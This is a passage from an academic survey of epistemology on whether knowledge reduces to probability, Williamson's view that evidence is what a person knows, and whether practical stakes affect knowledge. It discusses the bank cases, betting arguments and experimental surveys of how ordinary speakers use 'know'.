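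Closeness differs from probability. A lottery win is extremely improbable, but it is close, because very little would have to be different for a losing ticket to have won. A definition that relies on safety therefore uses closeness, which a reductionist has not explained.

### Knowledge relative to a question

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) make the most promising attempt to define knowledge by probability. They extend their question-relative rule for belief, on which a person rules out the least probable answers to a question and believes that one of the remaining answers is correct. For knowledge, any answer at least as probable as the true one must also stay open. A stricter version also keeps open the answers that are only somewhat less probable than the true one. The person knows everything they believe if the true answer is among the most probable, and knows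 less if it is improbable.

This gives the right result for Smith if the question is who will get the job and how many coins that man has. The true answer is Smith with ten coins, which has a probability of 0.001. Smith with three coins is equally probable, so Smith cannot rule it out and therefore does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins.

But suppose the question is whether the man who will get the job has ten coins. "Yes" is true and has a probability of 0.9614, so the account implies that Smith knows it. Goodman and Salow acknowledge that any true claim with a high enough probability counts as known relative to a yes-or-no question like this. They suggest that Gettier cases may be a reason to deny that any context supplies such questions. That would be a severe restriction, since people who wonder whether the bank is open seem to be asking a question of this kind.

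The account has strengths. Suppose a bag contains a fair coin and a double-headed one, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it 100 times. If it lands heads every time, the probability that it is the fair coin is 1 / (2¹⁰⁰ + 1), and the account implies that the person can know it is double-headed. Philosophers who doubt that people can know anything beyond what they have observed usually accept the probabilities, so Goodman and Salow can argue with them from shared premises.

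Goodman and Salow only partly reduce knowledge to probability. They assume that a person already knows their evidence, and then explain how knowledge can extend beyond it. The probabilities also come from a starting distribution updated on that evidence, not from the person's actual credences.

### Knowing without being confident

All these definitions assume that knowledge requires a high probability. *Knowledge by Constraint* (Holguín 2021) questions this with a case about cheating. Peggy and Pete have each memorized a set of exam answers, and then learn that one of them has the answers to a different exam. Peggy's sheet gives 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell, and Pete's gives 1991. Peggy can naturally say, "One of us knows what the answer to this question is." Since she has the right sheet, it seems to follow that she knows the answer, though her credence should be no higher than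 0.5. If there were 1,000 students and only one had the right sheet, her credence should be no higher than 0.001.

In an exam, "know" may just mean "can answer correctly". Holguín replies that people talk the same way outside exams, for example about two colleagues when one has the wrong room number for a meeting. But Holguín admits that many people find it less natural to say that Peggy knows *that* the Wall fell in 1989. Peggy would not assert it herself, either. The case is a reason not to assume that every ordinary use of "know" requires confidence, but it is a weak basis for a theory of knowledge.

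Another response to these difficulties is to stop asking about knowledge. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Credence-First Skepticism*, recommends this for debates about scepticism. Philosophers could ask how confident people should be that they are not dreaming, instead of whether they know it. Someone with a credence of 0.001 that they are dreaming might spread their arms to see if they can fly, if nobody is watching.

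In a comment on the same page, Clayton Littlejohn objects that confidence does not satisfy curiosity. Suppose Agnes was one of 100 prisoners in a yard, and 99 of them sang "Happy Birthday". Someone could be 0.99 confident that Agnes sang and still wonder whether she did. If he is right, people who want to know something want more than a high credence in the truth.

### Many small risks

If people can know claims that have a probability below 1, small risks of error can add up. Suppose a historian has carefully checked 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and that this is high enough for knowledge. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they are all true and she deduces their conjunction, does she know it?

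A reductionist with a threshold has to say that the historian doesn't know her book is free of errors, even if she knows every claim in it. A Lockean says the same about belief in the preface paradox, but this is harder to accept for knowledge. Mathematicians extend their knowledge by deducing conclusions from many premises, and it would be odd if the historian couldn't do the same with the claims in her book.

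Goodman and Salow avoid the problem by denying that she must know all the claims relative to a single question. In their example, ten people each toss a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.95, someone who asks how long the experiment will last can know that it will take between two and eight rounds, but not that there will be fewer than 70 tails. Someone who asks how many tails there will be can know that there will be between 2 and 18, but not that the experiment will end before the nineteenth round. On this view, people cannot always combine what they know about different questions.

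In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) keeps the principle that competent deduction from known premises yields knowledge. The historian knows each claim and, having deduced the conjunction, knows that too, even though it is improbable that she knows it. Williamson supports this with a mathematical model, which water tanks can illustrate.

Suppose there are 100 tanks. The level in each is a whole number from 0 to 198, and every level is equally probable beforehand. An inspector can judge each level by eye only to within 99 units. In fact, every tank is full.

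1. When a tank is at 198, the inspector cannot rule out any level from 99 to 198. The tank is not empty at any of these levels, so she knows that it isn't empty.
2. If the level were 99, she could not rule out 0, and would not know that the tank wasn't empty. At any level from 100 to 198, she would know.
3. She would therefore know at 99 of the 100 levels that are open to her, so the probability that she knows is 0.99.
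4. The probability that she knows this about all 100 tanks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

The inspector knows that none of the tanks is empty, although it is unlikely, given her evidence, that she knows this. Williamson thinks that people mistake this low probability of knowing for a lack of knowledge, and so wrongly reject the principle about deduction.

In the model, the probability that no tank is empty is 1, and 0.37 is the probability that the inspector *knows* this. The model is therefore no answer to someone who thinks that each of the historian's claims has a 1 per cent chance of being false. Williamson answers that objection separately in *Probability and Danger* (2009), where he argues that safety depends on close possibilities and not on chances. If each of the 100 claims is true in every close possibility, so is their conjunction. Small chances of error add up when the claims are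 combined, but combining them does not make a distant possibility close. Williamson accepts that in extreme cases people can know truths that are objectively improbable.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio challenge this answer with an argument about falling marbles. According to quantum physics, a dropped marble has a minute chance of tunneling through the floor instead of landing on it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance is one in a trillion and that ten trillion people each drop a marble. The chance that no marble will tunnel is then about 1 in 22,000.

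1. Suppose that each person knows that their own marble will land on the floor.
2. Because knowledge requires safety, there is no close possibility in which any of these marbles tunnels.
3. But it is almost certain that at least one marble will tunnel.
4. If something is almost certain to happen, it could easily happen, so it happens in some close possibility.
5. There is therefore a close possibility in which at least one marble tunnels, which contradicts step 2.

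Nobody in this argument combines any beliefs, so giving up the principle about deduction would not help. Someone who wants to keep both safety and everyone's knowledge has to reject step 4, which is awkward because if a washing machine is very likely to break down, it is hard to deny that it could easily break down. The argument suggests that closeness and probability cannot be as independent as Williamson's answer requires, though it does not show that closeness is a kind of probability. Other accounts of risk are also still disputed. *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (Smith 2026) defends the normic account against the objection that risks add up.

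### Evidence as what a person knows

Williamson explains probability in terms of knowledge, which reverses the order that a reductionist wants. This is why the inspector's claim that no tank is empty has a probability of 1 on his account. In *E = K, but what about R?*, he starts from what evidence is for. Evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, good hypotheses explain it, and people use it to work out how probable a hypothesis is. Evidence has to be true to do this properly, since false evidence could rule out a true hypothesis. A person must also have access to it, and the obvious form of access is knowledge. Williamson concludes that a person's evidence is everything they know and nothing else.

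The *evidential probability* of a claim is then its probability given everything the person knows. Suppose a detective is about to examine a knife, and the probabilities before she looks are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Murder weapon | Not the murder weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Blood on the knife | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| No blood on the knife | 0.05 | 0.55 |

She looks and sees that there is blood on the knife. She now knows this, so it becomes part of her evidence and excludes the bottom row. The probability that there is blood on the knife is 0.40 / 0.40 = 1. The probability that it is the murder weapon rises from 0.35 to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

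Suppose instead that the knife is clean and she only hallucinates the blood. She does not know that there is blood on it, so that is not part of her evidence. If she forms no thoughts about how the knife *looks*, her evidence may not have changed, and the probability that there is blood on it is still 0.40. Thomas Kelly objects that her belief is more reasonable than one she had adopted on a whim. Williamson replies that her belief comes from good habits of perception, which normally produce knowledge but failed to do so here, even though she lacks good evidence for it. His reply explains why nobody would criticize her, but it requires giving up the common assumption that someone who reasonably trusts a hallucination has evidence for what they believe.

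In the simple finite models that Williamson uses, a person knows a claim exactly when its evidential probability is 1. Using this equivalence to define knowledge would be circular, because one must determine what the person knows before calculating the probability. The theory also takes the starting probabilities for granted.

### Betting on what you know

If whatever people know has a probability of 1, it seems that the detective should bet her life against a penny that there is blood on the knife, but she would be mad to do so. The view that belief is credence 1 faces the same difficulty with extreme bets.

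Williamson distinguishes evidential probability from credence, so the detective's credence could be below 1 even though the evidential probability is 1. Her willingness to rely on what she knows may also fall as the stakes rise. These points explain how she could refuse the bet while still knowing that there is blood on the knife, but not why she would be right to refuse.

One possible reason is that she can know something without being certain that she knows it. Williamson illustrates how large this gap can be with an unmarked clock. Suppose someone can read it to within five minutes, and consider only whole minutes. At 4:00, they know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. At 4:01, they would know only that it was between 3:56 and 4:06. So they know that it is between 3:55 and 4:05 only if it is 4:00. That is one of the eleven times they cannot rule out, so the probability that they know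 it is 1/11, even though they do know it.

But Williamson does not think that such doubts always make it rational to hold back. He imagines a case in which it is rational for Hamlet to act if and only if Hamlet knows a certain claim. Hamlet does know it, though his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't. Williamson says that acting is still rational, and that Hamlet would have an excuse, but no justification, for failing to act. If the detective's choice were like Hamlet's, refusing the bet would be merely excusable, but it seems plainly right. Williamson could reply that knowing a claim does not always make it rational to rely on it. But then people cannot simply use evidential probabilities to calculate expected utility, and the theory needs another account of how they should choose. Some philosophers say instead that the offer of the bet makes the detective lose the knowledge.

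### Credence as belief about probability

Belief-first philosophers explain credence in terms of belief. For them, Amy's credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived is fundamentally a belief about probability.

The difficulty is to say what kind of probability the belief is about. It can't be objective chance, because the package has either arrived or not, and Amy knows the chance is therefore already 0 or 1. If the belief were about her own credence, the account would be circular. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) defends the view that credences are thoughts about evidential probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. This could explain why a person should not be 0.75 confident both that it will rain and that it won't, since the two thoughts would contradict each other. Critics reply that this explanation assumes the ordinary notion of evidential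 support obeys the laws of probability.

Lennertz's main concern is an objection based on evidence that a person cannot interpret. Suppose a mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy can't tell whether the claim is true, but she knows that her evidence settles it, so the evidential probability that the package has arrived is either 0 or 1. It still seems reasonable for her to have a credence of about 0.5, even though she clearly does not believe that the evidential probability is 0.5.

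Lennertz answers that Amy *accepts*, in Bratman's sense, that the probability is 0.5. She uses the figure to guide her decisions, as the budget planner does with the cost of roof repairs. Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is a credence. If it is, credences are still thoughts about probability, but not all of them are beliefs, so credence does not reduce to belief alone. If it isn't, Amy has no credence of 0.5, only an acceptance that guides her in the same way.

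Animals and young children present a different problem. A dog may be more confident that its owner is in the kitchen than in the garden, and look in the kitchen first, but it seems unlikely to have thoughts about how strongly its evidence supports each possibility. Williamson makes a similar point about a young child who can think that there is blood on a knife but cannot yet think that there *appears* to be. Lennertz mentions a published reply by Moon and Jackson. A defender might say that the dog represents one place as likelier without having a general concept of probability. But the more primitive this representation is, the more it looks like an ordinary credence.

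### Credences as knowledge

Moss accepts that credences are beliefs but denies that they are beliefs about evidential probability. Lennertz explains that, for Moss, the content of a credence is a set of probability spaces, which are ways of distributing probability over possibilities. The content of a 0.7 credence in rain, for example, would be the set of all probability spaces in which rain has a probability of 0.7. Such a credence need not be about evidence, which may make it easier to attribute to a dog.

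Moss also argues that credences can themselves be knowledge, because they can have features resembling truth, safety and sensitivity, and can be subject to Gettier cases. Suppose someone's weather app shows a 70 per cent chance of rain, and they become 0.7 confident that it will rain. Unknown to them, the app froze a week ago, but today's correct forecast is also 70 per cent. Their credence is reasonable, but it matches the forecast only by luck. A neighbour with a working app has the same credence and, unlike them, seems to know that rain is 70 per cent likely.

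If Moss is right, a person can have knowledge without being confident enough of anything to believe it outright. The historian could know that each of her claims is 99 per cent likely, even if she did not know that any of them was true. But this does not help to define knowledge in terms of credence. The two neighbours are equally confident of rain, but only one of them knows how likely it is, so that knowledge must depend on something other than the credence they share.

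## Whether higher stakes can take knowledge away

Some philosophers, unlike Williamson, think the detective would stop knowing that there was blood on the knife if someone offered her a bet of her life against a penny. Their view, called interest-relativism or pragmatic encroachment, implies that whether people know something can depend on their practical interests. This is welcome to anyone who thinks that "I know" is about risk. But defenders of the view also require truth and good evidence for knowledge, so low stakes cannot turn a lucky guess into knowledge.

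### The bank cases

Keith DeRose published the best-known cases in 1992. A couple drive to their bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their paychecks, see long queues and wonder whether to come back on Saturday. Stanley (2005), in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, retells the story with characters named Hannah and Sarah, who are not the Hannah and Sarah of the sandwich example.

- Low stakes: The couple have no bills to pay soon. Hannah found the bank open on a Saturday morning two weeks ago, and says she knows it will be open tomorrow.
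- High stakes: A bill is due and their account is nearly empty, so they must deposit the money by Saturday. Hannah has the same memory, but Sarah points out that banks do change their hours. Hannah agrees, and says she doesn't know that the bank will be open.

The bank will in fact be open. Stanley judges that Hannah is right both when she says she knows this and when she says she doesn't, although her evidence is the same, and concludes that her interests make the difference. In DeRose's high-stakes version, which *Against Contextualism* (2013) quotes, the speaker is as confident as before, so a loss of confidence cannot explain why he stops claiming to know.

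The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the high-stakes version mentions a way of being wrong. In *Knowledge ascriptions and the psychological consequences of changing stakes*, Nagel (2008) reports that Jonathan Schaffer wrote versions in which nobody mentions error and tended to judge that the person knew in both. Nagel instead added Sarah's warning to the low-stakes version. Hannah still seemed to know, and Sarah just seemed neurotic.

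### An argument from betting

Interest-relativists also have an argument that does not depend on these judgments. Suppose a customer knows that the bank is open, on evidence that makes this 0.99 probable. Someone then offers the customer a bet that pays $1 if the bank is open and loses $999 if it is shut. By the threshold formula, the bet is worth taking only if the probability is above 0.999. At 0.99, its expected value is $0.99 − $9.99, or −$9.

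1. Before the offer, the customer knows that the bank is open.
2. After the offer, it is not rational to accept the bet.
3. Accepting would be the best choice if the bank were open. So it is not rational for the customer to act as if the bank is open.
4. A person knows a claim only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. This is the knowledge-action principle.
5. So after the offer, the customer no longer knows that the bank is open.

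The bank is still open and the evidence is the same, so the offer must have taken the knowledge away. Gao (2016) sets out several arguments of this kind in *Belief, Knowledge and Action*. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath base theirs on fallibilism, the view that people can know things that have a small chance of being false. Any such chance, however small, will matter to some choice.

Hawthorne (tentatively), Stanley, Fantl and McGrath, and Weatherson all accept that a person's interests can affect what they know. Anyone who rejects this has to reject one of the premises. Those who think that knowledge requires certainty deny that the customer ever knew. Others reject the knowledge-action principle. Weatherson (2024) notes in *Interests* that one could also deny step 2, on the grounds that a customer who knows the bank is open also knows that the bet will pay. But that would make it rational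 to take absurd risks on anything one knows. Weatherson's impression is that most philosophers who write about such cases hold that the person still knows and reject the principle.

### Requiring certainty

If knowledge requires certainty, the principle holds and the stakes don't affect knowledge, because no bet is too risky for someone who is rightly certain of winning. In 1975, Peter Unger used this requirement to argue that people know very little. If he is right, Hannah would be wrong to say "I know" even when nothing depends on it.

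Woodard's *Why Double-Check?* (2022) draws on work by Stanley and Beddor to argue against the requirement. It makes sense to say that a cautious friend knows which party a politician belongs to but is somewhat unsure of it. Adding "and in fact I'm certain of it" to "I know it" also seems to say something more, whereas adding "and indeed it's true" does not. A defender of the requirement can reply that people speak loosely about knowledge, as they do about the time. This would explain why Hannah withdraws her claim when a mistake matters, but strictly speaking, people would still not know most of what they say they know.

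### Rejecting the knowledge-action principle

The principle draws support from how people criticize and defend actions. A mother may tell her daughter that she shouldn't have left a party so late, because she didn't know there would be a bus. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, replies that such remarks give it little support. If Alison gets the biggest portion of stew because she is training for a marathon, it doesn't follow that every marathon runner should get the biggest portion, even when someone else is starving. The mother could also have complained that her daughter wasn't *certain* there would be a bus.

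Brown also gives counterexamples. In one, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking.

An interest-relativist can say that the surgeon lost her knowledge when she reached the operating table. Brown objects that this reply is circular if the principle is meant to support interest-relativism. Hawthorne and Stanley offer two other replies. The first is that the surgeon may know which kidney it is without knowing that she knows. Brown answers that this is plausible only for borderline knowledge, and the surgeon's knowledge rests on a careful examination and test results. The second is that operating without checking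 might be reasonable in itself but would show a habit that leads to disaster. Brown answers that if the disaster is close enough to worry about, the surgeon's belief is not safe, and so on a widespread view is not knowledge.

The nurse's remark sounds natural, but it doesn't settle the matter. If someone at the operating table asked the surgeon herself whether she knew which kidney to remove, she might well say "Let me look."

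Weatherson defends the principle with an example from game theory. Two ice cream trucks must each choose one of five places on a beach, with two customers at each place who will buy from the nearer truck. If the rival parks at place 1, an owner would sell eight ice creams from place 2 but seven from place 3. But a rational rival won't park at place 1, which always sells less than place 2, or at place 5, which always sells less than place 4. An owner who knows that the rival is rational can therefore ignore both possibilities, and place 3 is then the best choice. Weatherson concludes that knowing something is enough to leave the alternatives out of a decision.

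Place 3 yields one more sale than place 2 unless the rival parks at place 1, so it is the better choice as long as the probability of that is below one half. The owner can therefore get the right answer without knowledge, and loses nothing by ignoring a small risk, so the example doesn't show that knowledge is always enough.

### Acting without knowledge

Stephen Schiffer objects to the converse principle, which Hawthorne and Stanley also accept, that people should rely on a claim in deciding what to do only if they know it. *Partial Reliance* (Schulz 2022) discusses Schiffer's example of Jane, who takes an umbrella because she has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 1 and getting wet has a disutility of 10. Leaving it at home has an expected disutility of 4, so she is right to take it, though she neither knows nor believes that it will rain.

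Hawthorne and Stanley reply that Jane acts on her knowledge that the chance of rain is 40 per cent. Schiffer objects that she could act just as sensibly without having the concept of probability. Moss can say that Jane's credence is itself knowledge. Alexander Jackson (not the Jackson who wrote *Belief and Credence*) denies that Jane's reason for acting is that it will rain, since if she believed that, she might stay at home. Schulz develops this reply by distinguishing full reliance on a claim, in which one ignores the possibility that it is false, from partial reliance, which goes with credence. On this view, only full reliance would require knowledge.

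This deals with Jane, but not with a case of Brown's about full reliance, in which a woman checks an online timetable and plans to catch the 12.20 train. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Her belief that there is a 12.20 is true only by luck, so she doesn't know it, but she seems to do nothing wrong in relying on it. Both examples suggest that people can manage risk well without knowledge. Neither affects the argument from betting, which requires only that knowing a claim makes it rational to act on it.

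### Checking what one knows

People often check things they already seem to know. In Woodard's examples, Riley, who is good at algebra, works out that x = 15 and then checks the answer by putting 15 back into the equation. Two other students, Alysha and Brad, know the answers to many questions in a maths exam, but only Alysha has studied enough to finish early and check hers. It would be strange if Alysha stopped knowing her answers while she checked them, but Brad still knew his because he didn't have time to check.

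Hawthorne and Stanley have some sympathy for the opposite view, that a person who knows the coffee pot is off shouldn't go back to check. Weatherson's test for knowledge, which has a similar result, says that a person knows a claim only if supposing it true would make no difference to the rational answer to any question they face. Woodard applies the test to LeBron, who believes that the train at platform A goes to Manhattan but could very easily check. If he supposed he was right, he would see no point in checking, but he does see a point, so by the test he doesn't know.

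Woodard replies that some people who check pass the test. Riley wants to be surer of the answer, and would want this even supposing that x = 15. This reply doesn't work for Deming, who has locked her front door but goes back to try the handle. In her case, Woodard suggests that knowing a claim permits a person to act as if it were true but doesn't require them to. That seems right for ordinary checking, since Deming could also reasonably have gone straight to work. But it doesn't show that the customer still has knowledge, because it would be irrational for them to take the bet.

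### The Agincourt game

Most interest-relativists appeal to high stakes, but Weatherson's main example is a quiz with a $50 prize. Anisa has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, which is true. The next day she plays a game in which she sees one sentence in red and one in blue, picks a colour, and says whether the sentence in that colour is true. She wins $50 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four", and the blue sentence is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415." Anisa picks blue, says the sentence is true, and wins.

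Her choice seems irrational, because blue was slightly riskier than red and paid no more. Compared with picking red, relying on the date gains her $0 if it is right and loses her $50 if it is wrong, so her threshold credence is 50 / (50 + 0) = 1. As with the customer who could look up the bank's hours in two seconds, the odds are long although little is at stake.

Weatherson therefore holds that long odds take knowledge away, whether or not much is at stake. Brown had already noticed that small bets are a problem for views on which only high stakes can do this. A woman who knows she was born in England would be foolish to risk £3 on it to win a tiny fraction of a penny.

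Weatherson reports having no clear intuition about whether Anisa knows the date during the game. He infers that she doesn't, because if she did, she would know that blue would win $50, just as red would, and would have no reason to prefer red.

Someone who thinks Anisa keeps her knowledge needs another reason for her to pick red. One suggestion is that red is more likely to win. If the probability that the game works as described is 0.95 and the probability that the date is right is 0.99, red has a 0.95 chance of winning and blue has a chance of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. This is a better suggestion than that she should rely only on what is certain, because she can't be certain of the rules either. Game shows sometimes fail to pay, and contestants sometimes misunderstand instructions.

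Weatherson gives two cases against this explanation. If the blue sentence were "Thirteen times seventeen equals two hundred and twenty-one", it would have a probability of 1, as every truth of arithmetic does in standard models, but red would still be the better choice. In the other case, Parveen is playing the game in a restaurant and has just seen her friend Rahul across the room, though she thought he was living in Italy. The blue sentence says that Rahul is in the restaurant, and she should still pick red. But his presence would normally be part of her evidence and so have a probability of 1. Anyone who explains her choice by probabilities would have to deny that such facts are ever part of anyone's evidence, and Weatherson thinks this denial leads to scepticism.

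The arithmetic case mainly shows that the standard models are idealized. A real contestant is less sure of 13 × 17 than of 2 + 2, and could reasonably act on the difference. Parveen's case is a serious problem for Williamson, who identifies evidence with knowledge. It is less serious for someone who thinks her evidence is only that she saw a man who looked like Rahul, but they must then explain how such evidence can support beliefs about the world.

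Those who give up the principle also have to accept some strange conversations. Weatherson imagines Chamari, who sensibly refuses to bet on the battle's date because humanity would be doomed if she were wrong. If she still knows the date, she should be able to say that the battle took place in 1415. But when asked why she refused the bet, she will say that it might not have. She then has to say that the battle took place in 1415 but might not have, which sounds like a contradiction.

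### Rival accounts of the bank cases

The main theories differ most clearly when the speaker and the person they are talking about have different stakes. In an example from Alexander Jackson's *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, Bill has no urgent reason to deposit his cheque. He tells Hannah that he knows the bank will be open on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday a couple of months ago. Hannah has the same evidence as Bill, but she has a large payment due, and she tells Sarah that Bill doesn't know.

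| | Bill says "I know" | Hannah says "Bill doesn't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-relativism | True | False |
| Contextualism | True | True |
| Classical invariantism | True only if such evidence is enough for anyone | False only if such evidence is enough for anyone |

The interest-relativist holds that Bill's own stakes matter, so Hannah is wrong about him. Her remark still sounds right, and the interest-relativist has to explain why readers make this mistake. Perhaps they judge Bill by the standard that suits Hannah's situation.

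Contextualists such as DeRose and Stewart Cohen do not need to find a mistake. On DeRose's definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, the standards a person must meet to count as "knowing" vary with the context in which someone uses the word. Bill meets his own relaxed standard but not Hannah's strict one, so they don't contradict each other. In the same way, two people can seem to disagree about whether someone is "rich" when they are using different standards of wealth.

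Contextualism has difficulty explaining how speakers judge their own earlier claims. Suppose Hannah said on Thursday, before she heard about the payment, that she knew the bank opened on Saturdays. If Sarah reminds her of this on Friday, a contextualist should expect her to reply that what she said was true, though she didn't know it. People are more likely to take the earlier claim back. Weatherson credits John MacFarlane with this objection. Interest-relativism has a similar difficulty. It would be odd for Anisa to say during the game that she knew the date that morning, though on Weatherson's view she did. Weatherson admits that contextualists can explain this more easily, and points out that the two views are compatible.

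Classical invariantists hold that the standard for knowledge is the same whatever the stakes. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, notes that they explain the apparent effect of stakes by traditional factors, such as a lack of outright belief. Patrick Rysiew argues that Hannah avoids saying "I know", even though it is true, because saying it would suggest that she can rule out a change of hours. Gao reports the objection that it would be just as natural for Hannah to *think* that she doesn't know, without saying anything.

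Nagel's explanation is psychological. People with a lot to lose usually look for more information before making up their minds, and are less confident than others with the same evidence. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski describes this in terms of "need for closure", the desire to reach any answer, which is unrelated to closure under conjunction. In one experiment, participants tried to identify digits flashed on a screen, and could repeat the flash as often as they liked. Those with a high need for closure stopped sooner and were more confident than those with a low need.

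Fear of making a serious mistake lowers the need for closure, so Hannah is probably still making up her mind in the high-stakes case. On the traditional view, knowledge requires belief, so she can't know until she has made up her mind. Nagel supports this with a case of Schaffer's in which the stakes are high but Sam has only a moment to decide whether to check the bank's hours or buy his wife a present that might save their relationship. He buys the present. Schaffer tends to judge that Sam knows the bank will be open, which suggests that having settled the question matters more than the stakes.

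A critic could stipulate that Hannah is equally confident in both cases. Nagel replies that readers would then suspect her of thinking carelessly. For example, Mack, an oncologist, diagnoses a real patient correctly while rushing to get to the shops. His twin brother Jack reaches the same diagnosis, with the same confidence, in a quiet practice test. It is easier to say that Jack knows than that Mack does, but haste makes errors more likely. Mack might have reached a different diagnosis if the lab reports had been in a different order.

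Nagel's account explains Mack better than it explains DeRose's own case, in which the speaker stays confident but is careful enough to go into the bank and make sure. Even where it works, it explains only why people deny that someone knows. The argument from betting and the Agincourt game rely instead on judgments about what people should do. A classical invariantist therefore still has to reject the knowledge-action principle or hold that knowledge requires certainty.

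### Losing knowledge because of a bet

Interest-relativism implies that a stranger can take away someone's knowledge by offering a bet, and presumably restore it by withdrawing the offer. Gao mentions Michael Blome-Tillmann's objection that the view also makes very odd sentences true, such as that a woman knows something but wouldn't know it if it were more important.

On Weatherson's version, a person can lose knowledge even through idle thought. Suppose a customer wonders exactly how probable it is that the bank is open, and correctly answers 0.99. If they suppose that the bank is open, the answer becomes 1. Because the supposition changes the answer, the customer doesn't know that the bank is open while they are thinking about the question. Weatherson counts this as an advantage, because it explains why people shouldn't reason from "My ticket has a 0.999999 probability of having lost"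 to "My ticket has lost." But it also makes knowledge very fragile, since a customer can lose it just by wondering how likely they are to be right.

Weatherson replies that every theory of these cases has some implausible result. If knowledge requires certainty, Anisa learned nothing from a reliable book. If knowing something always makes it rational to act on it, however long the odds, she was right to pick blue. If she kept her knowledge and should have picked red, it can be irrational to do what one knows will turn out best. One of these theories must be true, so an implausible result doesn't prove a theory false. Weatherson also defends the strange-sounding result that people can regain knowledge by losing interest in a question, on the grounds that the evidence provides the knowledge and the interest only blocked it.

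The first reply saves interest-relativism from outright refutation, but some of these results are easier to accept than others. People will say that a surgeon knows which kidney to remove and should check anyway, but hardly anyone would say that she knew in the morning, stopped knowing at the operating table, and would know again if someone cancelled the operation.

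## Experiments on stakes and the word "know"

Several arguments about stakes depend on what ordinary speakers would say about people like Hannah and the surgeon. DeRose thinks that the way people use "know" outside philosophy is the best evidence for contextualism, but philosophers at first relied mainly on their own reactions to the cases. Researchers have since surveyed thousands of people, mostly using three designs:

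- *Evidence-fixed:* Participants read about someone who may or may not know something, and judge whether they do. The person has the same evidence in every version of the story, but more to lose in some versions than in others.
- *Evidence-seeking:* Participants say how much evidence someone would need to gather before they know something.
- *Retraction:* Participants imagine that they have claimed to know something and then learn that a mistake would be costly. They say whether they stand by the claim.

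If "I know" expresses a decision to rely on a claim, people should be slower to say it, and quicker to take it back, when relying on the claim is riskier.

### Judging a claim on fixed evidence

In 2010, Wesley Buckwalter published a survey in which people rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that a speaker in a bank case was telling the truth when saying "I know the bank will be open on Saturday." According to *On an Alleged Truth/Falsity Asymmetry in Context Shifting Experiments*, their agreement did not differ significantly between low and high stakes. DeRose objected that Buckwalter's speaker claims to know in both versions, while the speaker in DeRose's own cases claims to know when little is at stake and says he doesn't know when the stakes are high.

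Turri later found that people tend to agree with whatever a character says about their own knowledge, even when the stakes don't vary. DeRose's version could therefore produce the pattern he expects even if stakes made no difference.

In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019) tested a bank case with two versions on 4,504 people at nineteen sites in fifteen countries. In both versions, Bob says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday because it was open when he went there on a Saturday two weeks ago, and his wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. In the high-stakes version, a very important cheque of theirs will bounce if they don't deposit the money by Monday morning. The researchers analysed the answers of the 3,530 people who correctly said how important the deposit was.

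| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Said that Bob's claim to know was true | 85% | 82% |
| Said that Bob knows, and doesn't just think he knows | 63% | 58% |

Rose and colleagues included the stricter question because people sometimes answer from a character's point of view, as sports fans do when they say they "knew" their team would lose. Both differences between low and high stakes are statistically significant, but mainly because the sample is so large. Their effect sizes are 0.051 and 0.054 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and by convention even a "small" effect starts at 0.1. Higher stakes lowered the figures by no more than 5 percentage points, compared with more than 20 for the stricter wording.

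Stakes had a significant effect in Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan on the first question, and in Germany and the United States on the stricter one. No site showed the effect on both questions. With nineteen sites and the usual significance level of 0.05, about one site per question would show a significant effect by chance alone.

Rose and colleagues conclude that philosophers should take classical invariantism seriously. Their results weaken the bank cases as evidence about ordinary speech. Stanley argues from the judgment that the person with more at stake doesn't know, but more than four out of five participants said that Bob's claim to know was true even when he had a lot to lose.

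Perhaps the difference in stakes was too small. *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019) tested this with four levels of stakes in each of six stories. In one story, Elaine is correctly following a checklist to make a vaccine. A mistake would give one volunteer mild cold-like symptoms at the lowest level, and kill 100 volunteers after days of excruciating pain at the highest. The 97 participants rated whether Elaine knows that she is making the vaccine correctly, or whether she doesn't know it. Stakes had no detectable effect in any story, even though each participant read every level and could compare them.

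This design could still hide an effect. Participants gave high ratings for knowledge throughout, and Elaine's evidence may have been so good that she would count as knowing even by strict standards. Readers may also assume that someone responsible for 100 lives has checked more carefully, even if the story doesn't mention it.

Some researchers have found that stakes have an effect even when the evidence is fixed. Sripada and Stanley used stories about Hannah, who is allergic to a kind of pine nut that may be in her dinner, and found small effects in two of three pairs of stories. When Francis and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found an effect only in the third pair. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation, which they also call small. In both experiments, participants rated the strength of Hannah's evidence before saying whether she knew, which may have influenced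 their answers.

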